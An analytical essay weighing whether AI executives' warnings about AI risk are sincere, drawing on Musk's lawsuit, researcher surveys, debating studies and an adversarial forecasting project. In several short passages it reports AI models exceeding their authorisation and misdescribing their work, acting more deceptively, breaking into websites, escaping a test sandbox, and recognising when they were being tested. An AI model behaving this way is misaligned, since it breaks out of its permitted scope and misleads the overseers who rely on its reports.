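In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to *Hindustan Times*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it described its work to users. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was also more deceptive.

OpenAI has not said what the delay cost, but an earlier launch gives a sense of scale. Willison (2026) quotes *Financial Times* figures showing that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35%, or about $10 billion, to more than $40 billion in the quarter when it launched GPT-5.6. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have added as much, and its successor arrived six weeks after the planned date, the delay cost about $1.2 billion in revenue. This is probably too high, because other things helped sales in that quarter and customers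 could still buy OpenAI's existing models. If the new model would have added only a tenth as much, the loss was about $120 million.

OpenAI also gained from the decision. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its authority and then misdescribes what it did, so the fault Jain described makes the product worse as well as endangering others. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face and Australian government websites, and another break-in by a model with known faults would have invited lawsuits and harsher rules. A company that cared only about revenue might well have made the same choice.

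OpenAI stood to lose somewhat more from the decision because of competition. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 80,000 Hours points out that each week of waiting gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. But OpenAI had released another new model that same day, so it still had something to sell. That September it also abandoned the training of a different model, one of whose agents had escaped a secure test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI lost the computing power it had already used on that model, and outsiders don't know how much that was.

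An earlier decision suggests that OpenAI does not always wait for evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. Testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and they told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, according to 80,000 Hours. The two decisions are consistent if OpenAI holds back models with known faults but releases those whose safety is merely uncertain. Such a rule would prevent many accidents but offer little protection against a model that was good at hiding its faults.

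### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department began when the department, a customer, demanded to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

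Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan reports.

The direct loss was small. The department's contract with Anthropic, signed in 2025, was worth up to $200 million, about 2% of the company's $9 billion in annualised revenue at the end of that year. The larger danger was that other customers would leave, especially those who also sell to the military. Anthropic warns investors that customers may delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. By July its annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, according to Willison. If the dispute had lost the company business worth 3% of that, the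 loss would be about $2 billion a year, but nobody could detect it in the totals of a company growing so fast.

The department had threatened the designation beforehand, so Anthropic could foresee at least part of the harm when it refused. That makes the refusal better evidence of its intentions than the losses from the shutdown order in June, which it could hardly have expected. The harm also came gradually, and Anthropic could presumably have ended the dispute by accepting the department's terms, but it was still fighting in October, just before it sold its shares. An uncommitted company might have refused at first for the publicity, but would have had good reason to settle before then.

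Still, the refusal had benefits for Anthropic. Many engineers and private customers dislike mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so publicly opposing both probably helped it to recruit and to sell. The company also avoided blame for whatever the military might have done with Claude. Giving in after such a public refusal would have damaged the reputation for caution that Anthropic relies on, which may be part of why it held firm.

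The dispute also concerned how people use a model, not whether the model might escape control. In the same month, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind. It was willing to lose a customer over surveillance and weapons, but it would no longer promise to fall behind its competitors over dangers it describes as existential. Anthropic could defend both decisions, because refusing the department kept Claude out of uses the company opposed, while pausing alone might only have handed the lead to others. But the refusal does not prove that Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model.

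## Comparing public statements with earlier, private and independent ones

When Anthropic refused the Defense Department's demands, it had customers, investors and a reputation for caution to think about, so it is hard to tell how much it acted on principle and how much out of self-interest. Outsiders can try to tell by looking for statements that the same people made when they had less to gain. If Amodei warns of catastrophe only because the warnings help his company, we would not expect him to have worried before he had a company or to sound worried in private, nor would we expect researchers without his incentive to worry. Similarly, if Huang is calm only because Nvidia sells chips, we would expect people who don't sell chips to be less calm.

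Alexander uses two of these comparisons to argue that AI safety is not a corporate plot. He says that the companies' leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and that experts outside the companies are just as concerned. The evidence supports a weaker version of each claim.

### Before they had companies

On 27 October 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined a discussion about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked to prevent advanced AI from destroying humanity. Alexander cites the 62-page transcript as evidence that Amodei was discussing that danger when he had no job in technology.

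That is true, but Amodei spoke mostly as a sceptic. In the transcript (MIRI, 2013), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile and, once powerful enough, fills the universe with smiling faces. Amodei called this a strangely written AI, because it would need a detailed understanding of people to work at all. He accepted that an AI could in principle pursue a pointless goal such as making paperclips, but suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs might fail through their own mistakes before they became dangerous. When Yudkowsky imagined an AI predicting that tiny machines would consume the Earth if anyone switched the AI off, Amodei said people should switch it off anyway.

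According to its 2014 summary, MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript for clarity and privacy, so the wording may not be exact. But nobody editing it in 2013 could have meant to help a company that Amodei co-founded in 2021.

By July 2017, Dario Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI. Wiblin (2017) interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Amodei saw no reason in principle why human-level AI could not destroy humanity, and said people should take this seriously at the very least as a "tail risk" (an unlikely but terrible outcome). He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought it was the likely result. He said that things would perhaps most likely turn out fine, but that people should still take precautions, just as they install fire alarms. He also said he was not trying to slow AI down and might even be speeding it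 up a little.

Amodei now puts the probability of disaster at between 10% and 25% and wants the industry to slow down. These figures don't contradict what he said in 2017, because they still make a good outcome more likely than not. But few people would call a one-in-four chance a tail risk, and he has changed his mind about how fast the industry should move. He was worried before he had a company, and became more worried as the company grew. AI also became far more capable in those years, which would alarm a sincere person too.

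Amodei also had an incentive in the 2017 interview, because he was building a safety team and the podcast's web page invited listeners to apply. In 2013 he had much less to gain. For years afterwards, expressing fear of superintelligence was unlikely to impress other AI researchers. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, describes watching four White House symposia at which researchers repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

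Altman and Musk also gave early warnings. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At the time, he ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in August 2014, when his main companies made cars and rockets. Hassabis's views are harder to test this way because he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, before journalists often asked about the dangers of AI. Shane Legg, another co-founder, warned of the power of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, but that is only indirect evidence of what Hassabis thought.

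The idea that machines could take control is much older than any of these companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect it to happen at some stage. According to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian committee that such concerns go back decades and that it is "demonstrably false" to call them a corporate publicity stunt. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. The companies therefore did not invent the idea, but a chief executive could still adopt it because it was useful.

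### If the belief chose the business

A critic can accept that Amodei was worried early and still argue that his worry later became good for business. He and his co-founders left OpenAI, recruited people who shared their concerns and built a brand on caution. Their company would now suffer if he announced that the danger had passed. An incentive can sustain a belief it did not create, and can also affect how loudly someone expresses it.

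Suppose an observer considers three explanations for a chief executive's warnings about AI. She gives a 40% chance that he believes in the danger and describes it the same way whether or not it benefits his company, a 40% chance that he believes in it but stresses it when that suits the company, and a 20% chance that he made up the worry for business reasons. She estimates that 30% of people who believe in the danger would have left a record of their worry from before they had a company, compared with 1% of people who made it up. If she finds such a record, the chance that he made it up falls from 20% to under 1%, and the other two possibilities rise to just under 50% each. The record doesn't help her choose between those two, because a believer who stresses the danger when it suits his company is as likely to have left one as a believer who doesn't.

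### What they wrote in private

Much of what outsiders know about these leaders' private statements comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which put years of emails and notes on the public record. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) calls this essentially a technicality, and the verdict does not settle who had been honest. The table compares some private statements with public ones from about the same time.

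| Subject | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger, 2015** | Altman writes that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. | Altman tells Musk that almost certainly nobody can stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. |
| **Openness, 2015–16** | OpenAI says it will strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. | Sutskever tells Musk that OpenAI should become less open as AI gets closer, and that sharing everything helps recruitment for now. |
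| **Structure, 2017** | OpenAI presents itself as a nonprofit laboratory. | Brockman writes that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. |
| **Competition, 2017–18** | OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with, and help, a careful project that comes close to human-level AI first. | Hedley proposes a coalition of laboratories, and recalls Brockman asking how OpenAI could win. |

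Altman's private statements about the danger of AI agree with his public ones. *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, includes his message to Musk of May 2015 and another from June in which he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". But private statements have audiences too, and Altman was seeking the support of a very rich man who already feared AI. Musk's lawsuit later accused him of exploiting that fear. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Murati now runs a competing company, but if she is right, Altman's emails to Musk mainly show what he thought Musk wanted to hear. Altman also wrote in the May email that the project would obviously comply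 with and "aggressively support all regulation", but OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 nine years later.

A private statement is more convincing if it puts the writer's relationship with the recipient at risk. In September 2017 Musk, who had provided most of OpenAI's money, wanted control of its planned for-profit company. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" (AGI means artificial general intelligence), and that his terms would let him become a dictator if he chose. OpenAI's published timeline shows that Musk resigned as co-chair the following February. Brockman and Sutskever were also protecting their own power, but they could have refused him on less insulting grounds.

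Altman's evidence about Musk is weaker. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to control of OpenAI after Musk died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Such a remark would fit badly with Musk's stated aim of spreading the benefits of AI to everyone. But the account comes from Altman, whom Musk was suing, and people speculate aloud in negotiations without meaning it as a plan.

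The meaning of Brockman's notes is disputed, and each side quotes different passages. Musk's lawyers quoted an entry of 6 November 2017 in which Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a b-corp three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) responded with longer extracts, in which Brockman ranks a suitably controlled b-corp first and a well-funded nonprofit second. OpenAI says he was explaining why they should not give Musk the commitment he wanted. On that reading, Brockman was trying not to lie, but he also wrote that Musk would be right to say they had not been honest with him, because they still hoped to set up a for-profit company without him. *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports Brockman's testimony that he never committed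 to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, so the public description was accurate then, but it was a poor forecast, because OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. According to Newsday (2026), Brockman's stake is now worth nearly $30 billion, although he invested none of his own money. The notes show that he privately preferred a for-profit company before outsiders knew of it. They are weak evidence about whether he feared AI, since someone can fear a technology and still want shares in the company that builds it.

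In the private notes, Brockman also checked Musk's stated beliefs against his actions, as an outsider might. He recorded a discussion of why Musk would not risk his own money on OpenAI and give up his plans for Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wrote, "then why not?"

The plainest example of someone planning how a principle would look is in the notes of an earlier call, from September 2017. While discussing the move away from a pure nonprofit, Musk said that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". His opponents recorded and published the remark. It shows that he cared about appearances, but he could also have cared about the mission.

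Sutskever's email about openness, which he sent in January 2016 and OpenAI published in 2024, shows that a public principle also had a commercial use. The narrower meaning of OpenAI's name became public sooner, when Amodei told Wiblin in the 2017 podcast that "open" was meant to refer to sharing the benefits of AI, not releasing software. He did not mention that publishing research helped the company hire.

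Hedley's account of the argument over competition comes from *The New Yorker*'s April 2026 profile of Altman. Alexander reads the profile as showing that Amodei led a safety-focused faction that usually lost to Brockman's business-focused one. If so, Amodei was arguing for caution in private, where customers couldn't hear him. A trial exhibit slightly supports this. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup* reports that after Musk called an intern, Joshua Achiam, a "jackass" for challenging him about AI safety, Amodei helped present Achiam with a golden trophy of a donkey's backside. The trophy was a joke among colleagues, but it's hard to see it as marketing.

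Litigants and journalists choose what outsiders see. *The New Yorker* was investigating whether people could trust Altman, so it looked for material on that question. In court, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the lawyers concentrated on money and control. But a message in which Altman privately laughed at the danger would have helped Musk's side, and the best-known exhibits don't contain one, which is modest evidence that he did not write one. The copies of the documents also differ slightly. A reader of *OpenAI email archives* noticed that a sentence in one of Sutskever's emails is worded differently in the court exhibit than on OpenAI's website.

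Some people say AI company leaders are more alarmed in private than in public. Leahy and Gabe, who campaign for a halt to AGI development, wrote that many heads of AI companies privately admit that progress should stop in a saner world, but don't say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race. Coxon has also described fears that colleagues voiced in private. Leahy and Gabe name none of the leaders, and they have a cause to promote. One commenter objected to their calling this lying, since someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if that is all voters will accept. But if Leahy and Gabe's report is accurate, public warnings at the time understated what the speakers believed. Amodei's public call for a slowdown in 2026 has since narrowed the gap they described.

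### People without the same incentive

Alexander's main evidence about outside experts is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues. It covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Alexander says most of them were academics with no company affiliation. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Ten percent is the bottom of Amodei's range. The survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. About 72% of the researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

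An earlier round of the survey shows how rough such estimates are. In 2023, 2,778 researchers replied, about 15% of those invited. Between 38% and 51% of them put the probability of such a disaster at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. The median was 5% when they were asked whether advances in AI would cause one, and 10% when they were asked whether people's inability to control AI would. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable.

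Researchers who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer. If 15% of researchers reply and half of them give at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't show that most AI researchers hold this view unless those who didn't reply think much like those who did.

Academics have incentives too. Donors who fear a catastrophe pay for safety research, so a researcher who calls for more of it may be seeking money for her own field. Sceptics can gain attention and industry support. However, respondents to an anonymous survey get no publicity for their answers. Most AI researchers also work on making systems more capable, and strict rules could make that work harder, so they have some reason to play down the danger.

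The researchers might have picked up the worry from company leaders, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence. But Grace and her colleagues asked researchers a similar question in 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old and Anthropic did not exist. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction. Musk and Altman had already warned about AI by then, but they alone are unlikely to have persuaded the field.

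The figures Alexander quotes support his claim that many outsiders are worried, but showing that outsiders are just as worried as people inside the companies would require separate results for each group.

### When the employer changes

People who change employers allow a more direct comparison if their incentives change too. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to found modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, and has put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander says that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for a decade, which makes him a more useful test. If working for Google had been the reason for his alarm, leaving should have made him quieter, but he became much more outspoken. He said that recent progress in AI had changed his mind and that he had left to speak freely. Resigning also brought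 him attention, but he was 75 and already had computing's most prestigious prize, so he had little need for it.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared that prize, began warning publicly about AI in the same year, while he was a professor in Montreal. He later founded a nonprofit to develop safer AI and raised about $30 million for it. The nonprofit depends on donors who take the danger seriously, but he had spoken out before it existed.

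Yann LeCun, the third winner, has kept the opposite view. In 2014 he was one of the Facebook researchers Zuckerberg brought to his dinner with Musk. LeCun now runs his own AI company. Outsiders can learn little from this change of employer, because restrictions on AI could harm either company. His views on the danger before he joined Facebook in 2013 would be better evidence.

Paul Christiano, who worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a nonprofit that studies how to make AI do what people intend. He later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. He no longer had OpenAI's products to promote, although such a nonprofit needs donors who share its concerns.

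### Invention, timing and emphasis

The early statements show that Altman, Amodei and Musk did not invent the danger to sell products they already had. The surveys and Hinton's resignation show that people without AI companies to promote are afraid too. The private documents are weaker evidence that the leaders were not entirely pretending, because the writers usually wanted something from the reader. None of this evidence explains why a leader gave a particular warning when he did.

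In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to OpenAI's timeline, he started a competing company, xAI, that same month. He had been warning about AI since 2014, so he probably didn't invent the fear to justify the pause. But a pause would also have given xAI time to catch up, and we can't tell from those earlier warnings how much that mattered to him.

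Altman has changed his emphasis more than once. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that things were going to be great. In a September 2024 essay on the future of AI, the only specific harm he mentioned was disruption to jobs. Two years later he gave his warning to the United Nations Security Council. His opinion may have kept changing, or he may have adjusted a steady opinion to his audience, and his 2015 blog post is equally compatible with both explanations.

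To tell these apart, an observer would have to compare the dates of his statements with news about the technology and what OpenAI needed at the time. He sounded most cheerful while the models were improving quickly and the company was seeking money and light regulation. That fits the commercial explanation, but he may also have been reassured because ChatGPT mostly did what its users asked. The alarm of 2026 followed security incidents at OpenAI. These would have worried a sincere chief executive, and even an insincere one would have had little choice but to sound worried.

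## How sincere disagreement arises and how to test for it

If a chief executive's opinions shift with his company's needs, he is sincere every time he speaks, but those needs still shape what he says. Proof that Amodei or Huang believes what he says would therefore not show that he would believe it in another job.

### Arguing oneself into a belief

People who have to argue for a position tend to come to believe it. This is hard to demonstrate outside a laboratory because lobbyists and lawyers can usually choose whom they work for. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) avoids this problem by studying four international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against each motion. It surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions, including one on freedom of movement in the European Union.

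Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. Just before and just after each debate, they estimated the probability that certain statements were true, each of which would help one side if it were. They also estimated the probability that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. The researchers paid them for accuracy.

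At the start of the tournament, the two sides held the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by 7 percentage points on the facts and by 6 points on who would win. After an hour of hearing the other side, the gap on the facts had narrowed to about 5 points but the gap on winning had widened to about 8, although the debaters could now list more arguments for their opponents. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. A third measure, in which debaters divided money between charities, showed no clear bias before the debate.

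These effects are about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, and they come from 15 minutes of work for one side. Nobody has measured the effect of arguing one side for ten years with a fortune at stake.

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with colleagues, found similar biases when pairs of people negotiated over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. Both sides read the same file. In a 1993 experiment with 160 participants, those on the motorcyclist's side predicted that the judge would award about $14,500 more than those on the driver's side did. In a 1995 experiment, 28% of pairs failed to settle if they knew their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% if they learned their roles afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues note that a later replication found biases about half as large. Much of the bias seems to arise while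 people are taking in the evidence, and an AI executive almost always knows his role before he reads a safety report.

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others, since someone who believes a falsehood has no lie to hide. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes a laboratory test of this idea by Schwardmann and van der Weele. Participants who learned that they could earn money by convincing others of their high scores on an intelligence test became more confident of those scores, even when they were betting on the truth. Raising participants' confidence also made them more persuasive. In the debating study, too, debaters whose opinions happened to fit their side scored higher. If Trivers is right, an executive's evident conviction is weak evidence of whether his interests shaped his opinion.

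### Joining a company that suits one's beliefs

An employee's beliefs can also match her employer's interests because she chose the employer. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies will copy the practice. Mowshowitz, who quotes this, worries that some candidates may name such a practice mainly to show that they would fit in.

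Selection can produce large differences of opinion between companies without anyone changing their mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 engineers are worried about AI. A company known for caution hires 20% of the worried engineers and 5% of the rest, which gives it 40 of each. A company known for speed hires 5% of the worried engineers and 20% of the rest, which gives it 10 who are worried and 160 who aren't. Half of the first company's engineers are worried, compared with about 6% of the second's. An outsider might suspect that both companies had told their staff what to think.

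Selection means that people already hold their beliefs when they join a company that suits them, while self-persuasion means that they form the beliefs after joining. Amodei's record fits both, since he was worried early and became more so as his company grew. Hinton, who became more outspoken after leaving Google, fits neither very well. The comparison is impossible for Huang, who has sold chips since he co-founded Nvidia in 1993.

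### Mistakes and conflicts

A critic of an AI company has to decide whether to argue with it or fight it. Alexander's 2018 essay *Conflict vs. Mistake* describes two views of political disagreement. Mistake theorists see politics as like medicine, where the doctors all want the patient to recover but disagree about the diagnosis, so they need to debate it. Conflict theorists see politics as a war between groups that want different things, where arguments are mostly weapons. Alexander leans towards mistake theory.

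| | The company is honestly mistaken | The company knows better and is protecting its interests |
|---|---|---|
| **The critic argues with it** | Either of them may learn something. | The company uses the discussion to put off rules, and the critic loses time. |
| **The critic treats it as an enemy** | She ignores evidence that might have corrected her, and the company stops listening to her. | She wastes no time on debate, and turns to voters, courts and legislators. |

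People have done harm both by treating strategic doubt as sincere and by treating sincere disagreement as malicious. American tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking caused cancer, and in 1969 an executive at one of them wrote that "doubt is our product". People who answered each new doubt with another study lost time. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis had found that doctors could prevent fatal infections by washing their hands, and in the early 1860s he published open letters accusing sceptical colleagues of murder. Those colleagues were mostly mistaken rather than malicious, and the accusation gave them another reason not to listen.

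The two errors also differ in how easily a critic can discover them. A critic who argues with a strategist will eventually notice that evidence never changes his position, but one who refuses to argue with an honest opponent may never hear anything that reveals her mistake. That is a reason to begin by arguing, unless a decision is so urgent that the delay would determine the outcome.

Self-persuasion blurs Alexander's distinction, because a conflict of interest can lead someone to an honest mistake. Arguing with such a person can still help, but the debating study suggests that it will be slow.

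### Tests that use argument

A critic who argues with an opponent can watch how he handles the argument. In each test below, the opponent has to do something that should be easier for someone who means what he says.

| Test | What a sincere opponent should be able to do | How a practised strategist could pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Asking for a crux**, a claim that would change his conclusion if he changed his mind about it | Name one, and move when the evidence settles it | Name a finding that he knows will not arrive, or give way on a point that costs his company nothing |
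| **Recording forecasts in advance** | Give dates and probabilities, and let others score them | Forecast the technology honestly, and mislead people only about what they should do about it |
| **Betting** | Stake money on his forecasts | Count the stake as an advertising expense |
| **Stating the other side's case** | Give a summary that his opponents accept | Study them as a barrister studies the opposing side |
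| **Comparing standards of evidence** | Ask as much of conclusions he likes as of those he dislikes | Demand proof of everything when delay suits him |

Simple arithmetic can check whether someone treats a stated crux as evidence. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and an even chance that next year's tests will catch a model deceiving people. If catching one would raise his estimate to 30%, then catching none should lower it to 10%, because the two have to average 20%. If he replies that a clean result would only show how well the model hides its deception, he isn't treating the tests as evidence. A sceptic makes the same mistake if he finds a clean result reassuring but dismisses a bad one as a bug that somebody will fix.

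Scoring can make it pay to give an honest forecast. In the debating study, debaters received a lottery ticket whose chance of winning was

1 − (outcome − forecast)²,

where the outcome was 1 if a statement was true and 0 if it was false. Someone who thought a statement 70% likely to be true, and said so, had a 79% chance of winning. If she claimed to be certain, in order to look convinced, her chance fell to 70%. Executives usually face the opposite incentive, since a bold number gets more attention than a careful one.

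Few forecasts about AI are informative on their own. If one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, and the event does not happen, the rule above scores them 0.99 and 0.9999. It would take many such questions to tell which person judges better.

Bets on human extinction have a further problem, which is that nobody could collect if it happened. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got round this by having the sceptic pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Ignoring interest, these terms suit a borrower who thinks the chance of that happening is above one half. A bet of this size would not be evidence of a billionaire's beliefs, because a billionaire could easily afford to lose it.

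Asking someone to state the other side's case, which Caplan called the ideological Turing test, tests understanding more than sincerity. Someone who can't do it may have misunderstood the other side, and explaining the argument again might help.

A strategist could pass any one of these tests, but passing several would start to hurt him, because honest forecasts and real cruxes give regulators and competitors information they can use against him. The tests are worse at catching people who have persuaded themselves, like the debaters who were willing to bet on beliefs they had acquired 15 minutes earlier. These people are most likely to fail the comparison of standards, because they'll have examined the unwelcome evidence more strictly without noticing.

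### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Opponents can also apply these tests to each other. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, about threats to humanity. The experts thought extinction from AI was much more likely than the superforecasters did, and discussion hardly narrowed the gap. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a second attempt in April and May 2023, with 22 participants who had more time and more help.

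| | 11 sceptics | 11 worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Who they were** | Nine superforecasters and two experts | AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject |
| **Median time spent** | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| **Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start** | 0.10% | 25% |
| **The same, at the end** | 0.12% | 20% |
| **Chance of AI that outperforms people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100** | 90% | 88% |
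| **Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future** | 2450 | 2045 |
| **Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years** | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe here meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. All figures except the hours are median forecasts.

The participants read background material, debated online and held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. Both groups learned to state the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments had begun to take AI seriously, not because of anything a sceptic said.

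One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, based on the participants' own numbers. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are only partial evidence on this question, because the crux involves more than breaking into a network. The break-ins should still have moved the sceptics somewhat, since most of them distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

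The two groups seem to have started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, while the worried participants pointed to the large animals that died out on most continents after people arrived. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an especially informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Participants may have been sensibly drawing on their peers' judgement, or they may have been acting out of loyalty to them.

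Commercial interest probably doesn't explain most of this disagreement. Superforecasters don't sell chips or chatbots, and the report gives participants false names, so none of them could win publicity. Other interests may have played a part, since Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, paid for the project and recommended some of the worried participants. The organisers also picked people who strongly disagreed, and only 22 people took part. Even so, the project shows that a very wide gap can survive two months of apparently honest argument, so the gap between Huang and Amodei is not in itself evidence that either is pretending.

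Scholars in other fields report somewhat more movement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 questions from the first tournament had resolved by mid-2025, and the experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress on at least one question. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. The experts came closer, but this is weak evidence that their forecasts about extinction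 are more accurate. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute hopes that the questions due in 2030 will show whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views on the long-term danger.

### Huang and Amodei

Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei have been arguing in public since at least June 2025, and their dispute became much sharper after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. Three days later they appeared on the same stage at the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco, where Huang's advice was to run as fast as you can (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). On 29 September they met at a White House lunch, where Huang and others questioned Amodei about his warnings. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest, according to unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in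 *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026).

| | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Dario Amodei, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Interests** | Slower development or tighter export rules could cut sales of his chips. He also has a close relationship with a president who opposes AI regulation. | His company was ahead in September and about to sell shares. It gains from a reputation for caution and from limits on Chinese competitors. |
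| **Likely cruxes** | Whether engineers can control AI with the tools they have, and whether customers and existing laws punish unsafe companies enough | Whether abilities are outrunning safeguards, and whether an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the danger |
| **Checkable forecasts** | The world will not end by 2030. AI will not replace workers on a large scale. | By September 2027, misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By early 2027, AI could match top human experts. By 2031, AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. |

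Huang has more money at stake. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* puts Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue at $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year. Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Fight Splits the Industry in Two Camps* reports that shares in AI chip companies fell around the world after Amodei's essay, so Huang had an immediate reason to answer it. According to 财联社's *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026), Trump phoned Huang during a speech in Los Angeles the day before Dreamforce, and Huang put him on loudspeaker. Trump called the talk of danger a hoax, and Huang praised his grasp of the problem. But Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so Huang has something to lose if Anthropic does badly.

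Amodei was preparing to tell investors that Anthropic's potential market was worth more than $30 trillion, and Karpf contrasts that figure with Amodei's plea for restraint. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to giving him so much power. These views are consistent, because someone can be sincere and still have too much influence.

#### Where they actually disagree

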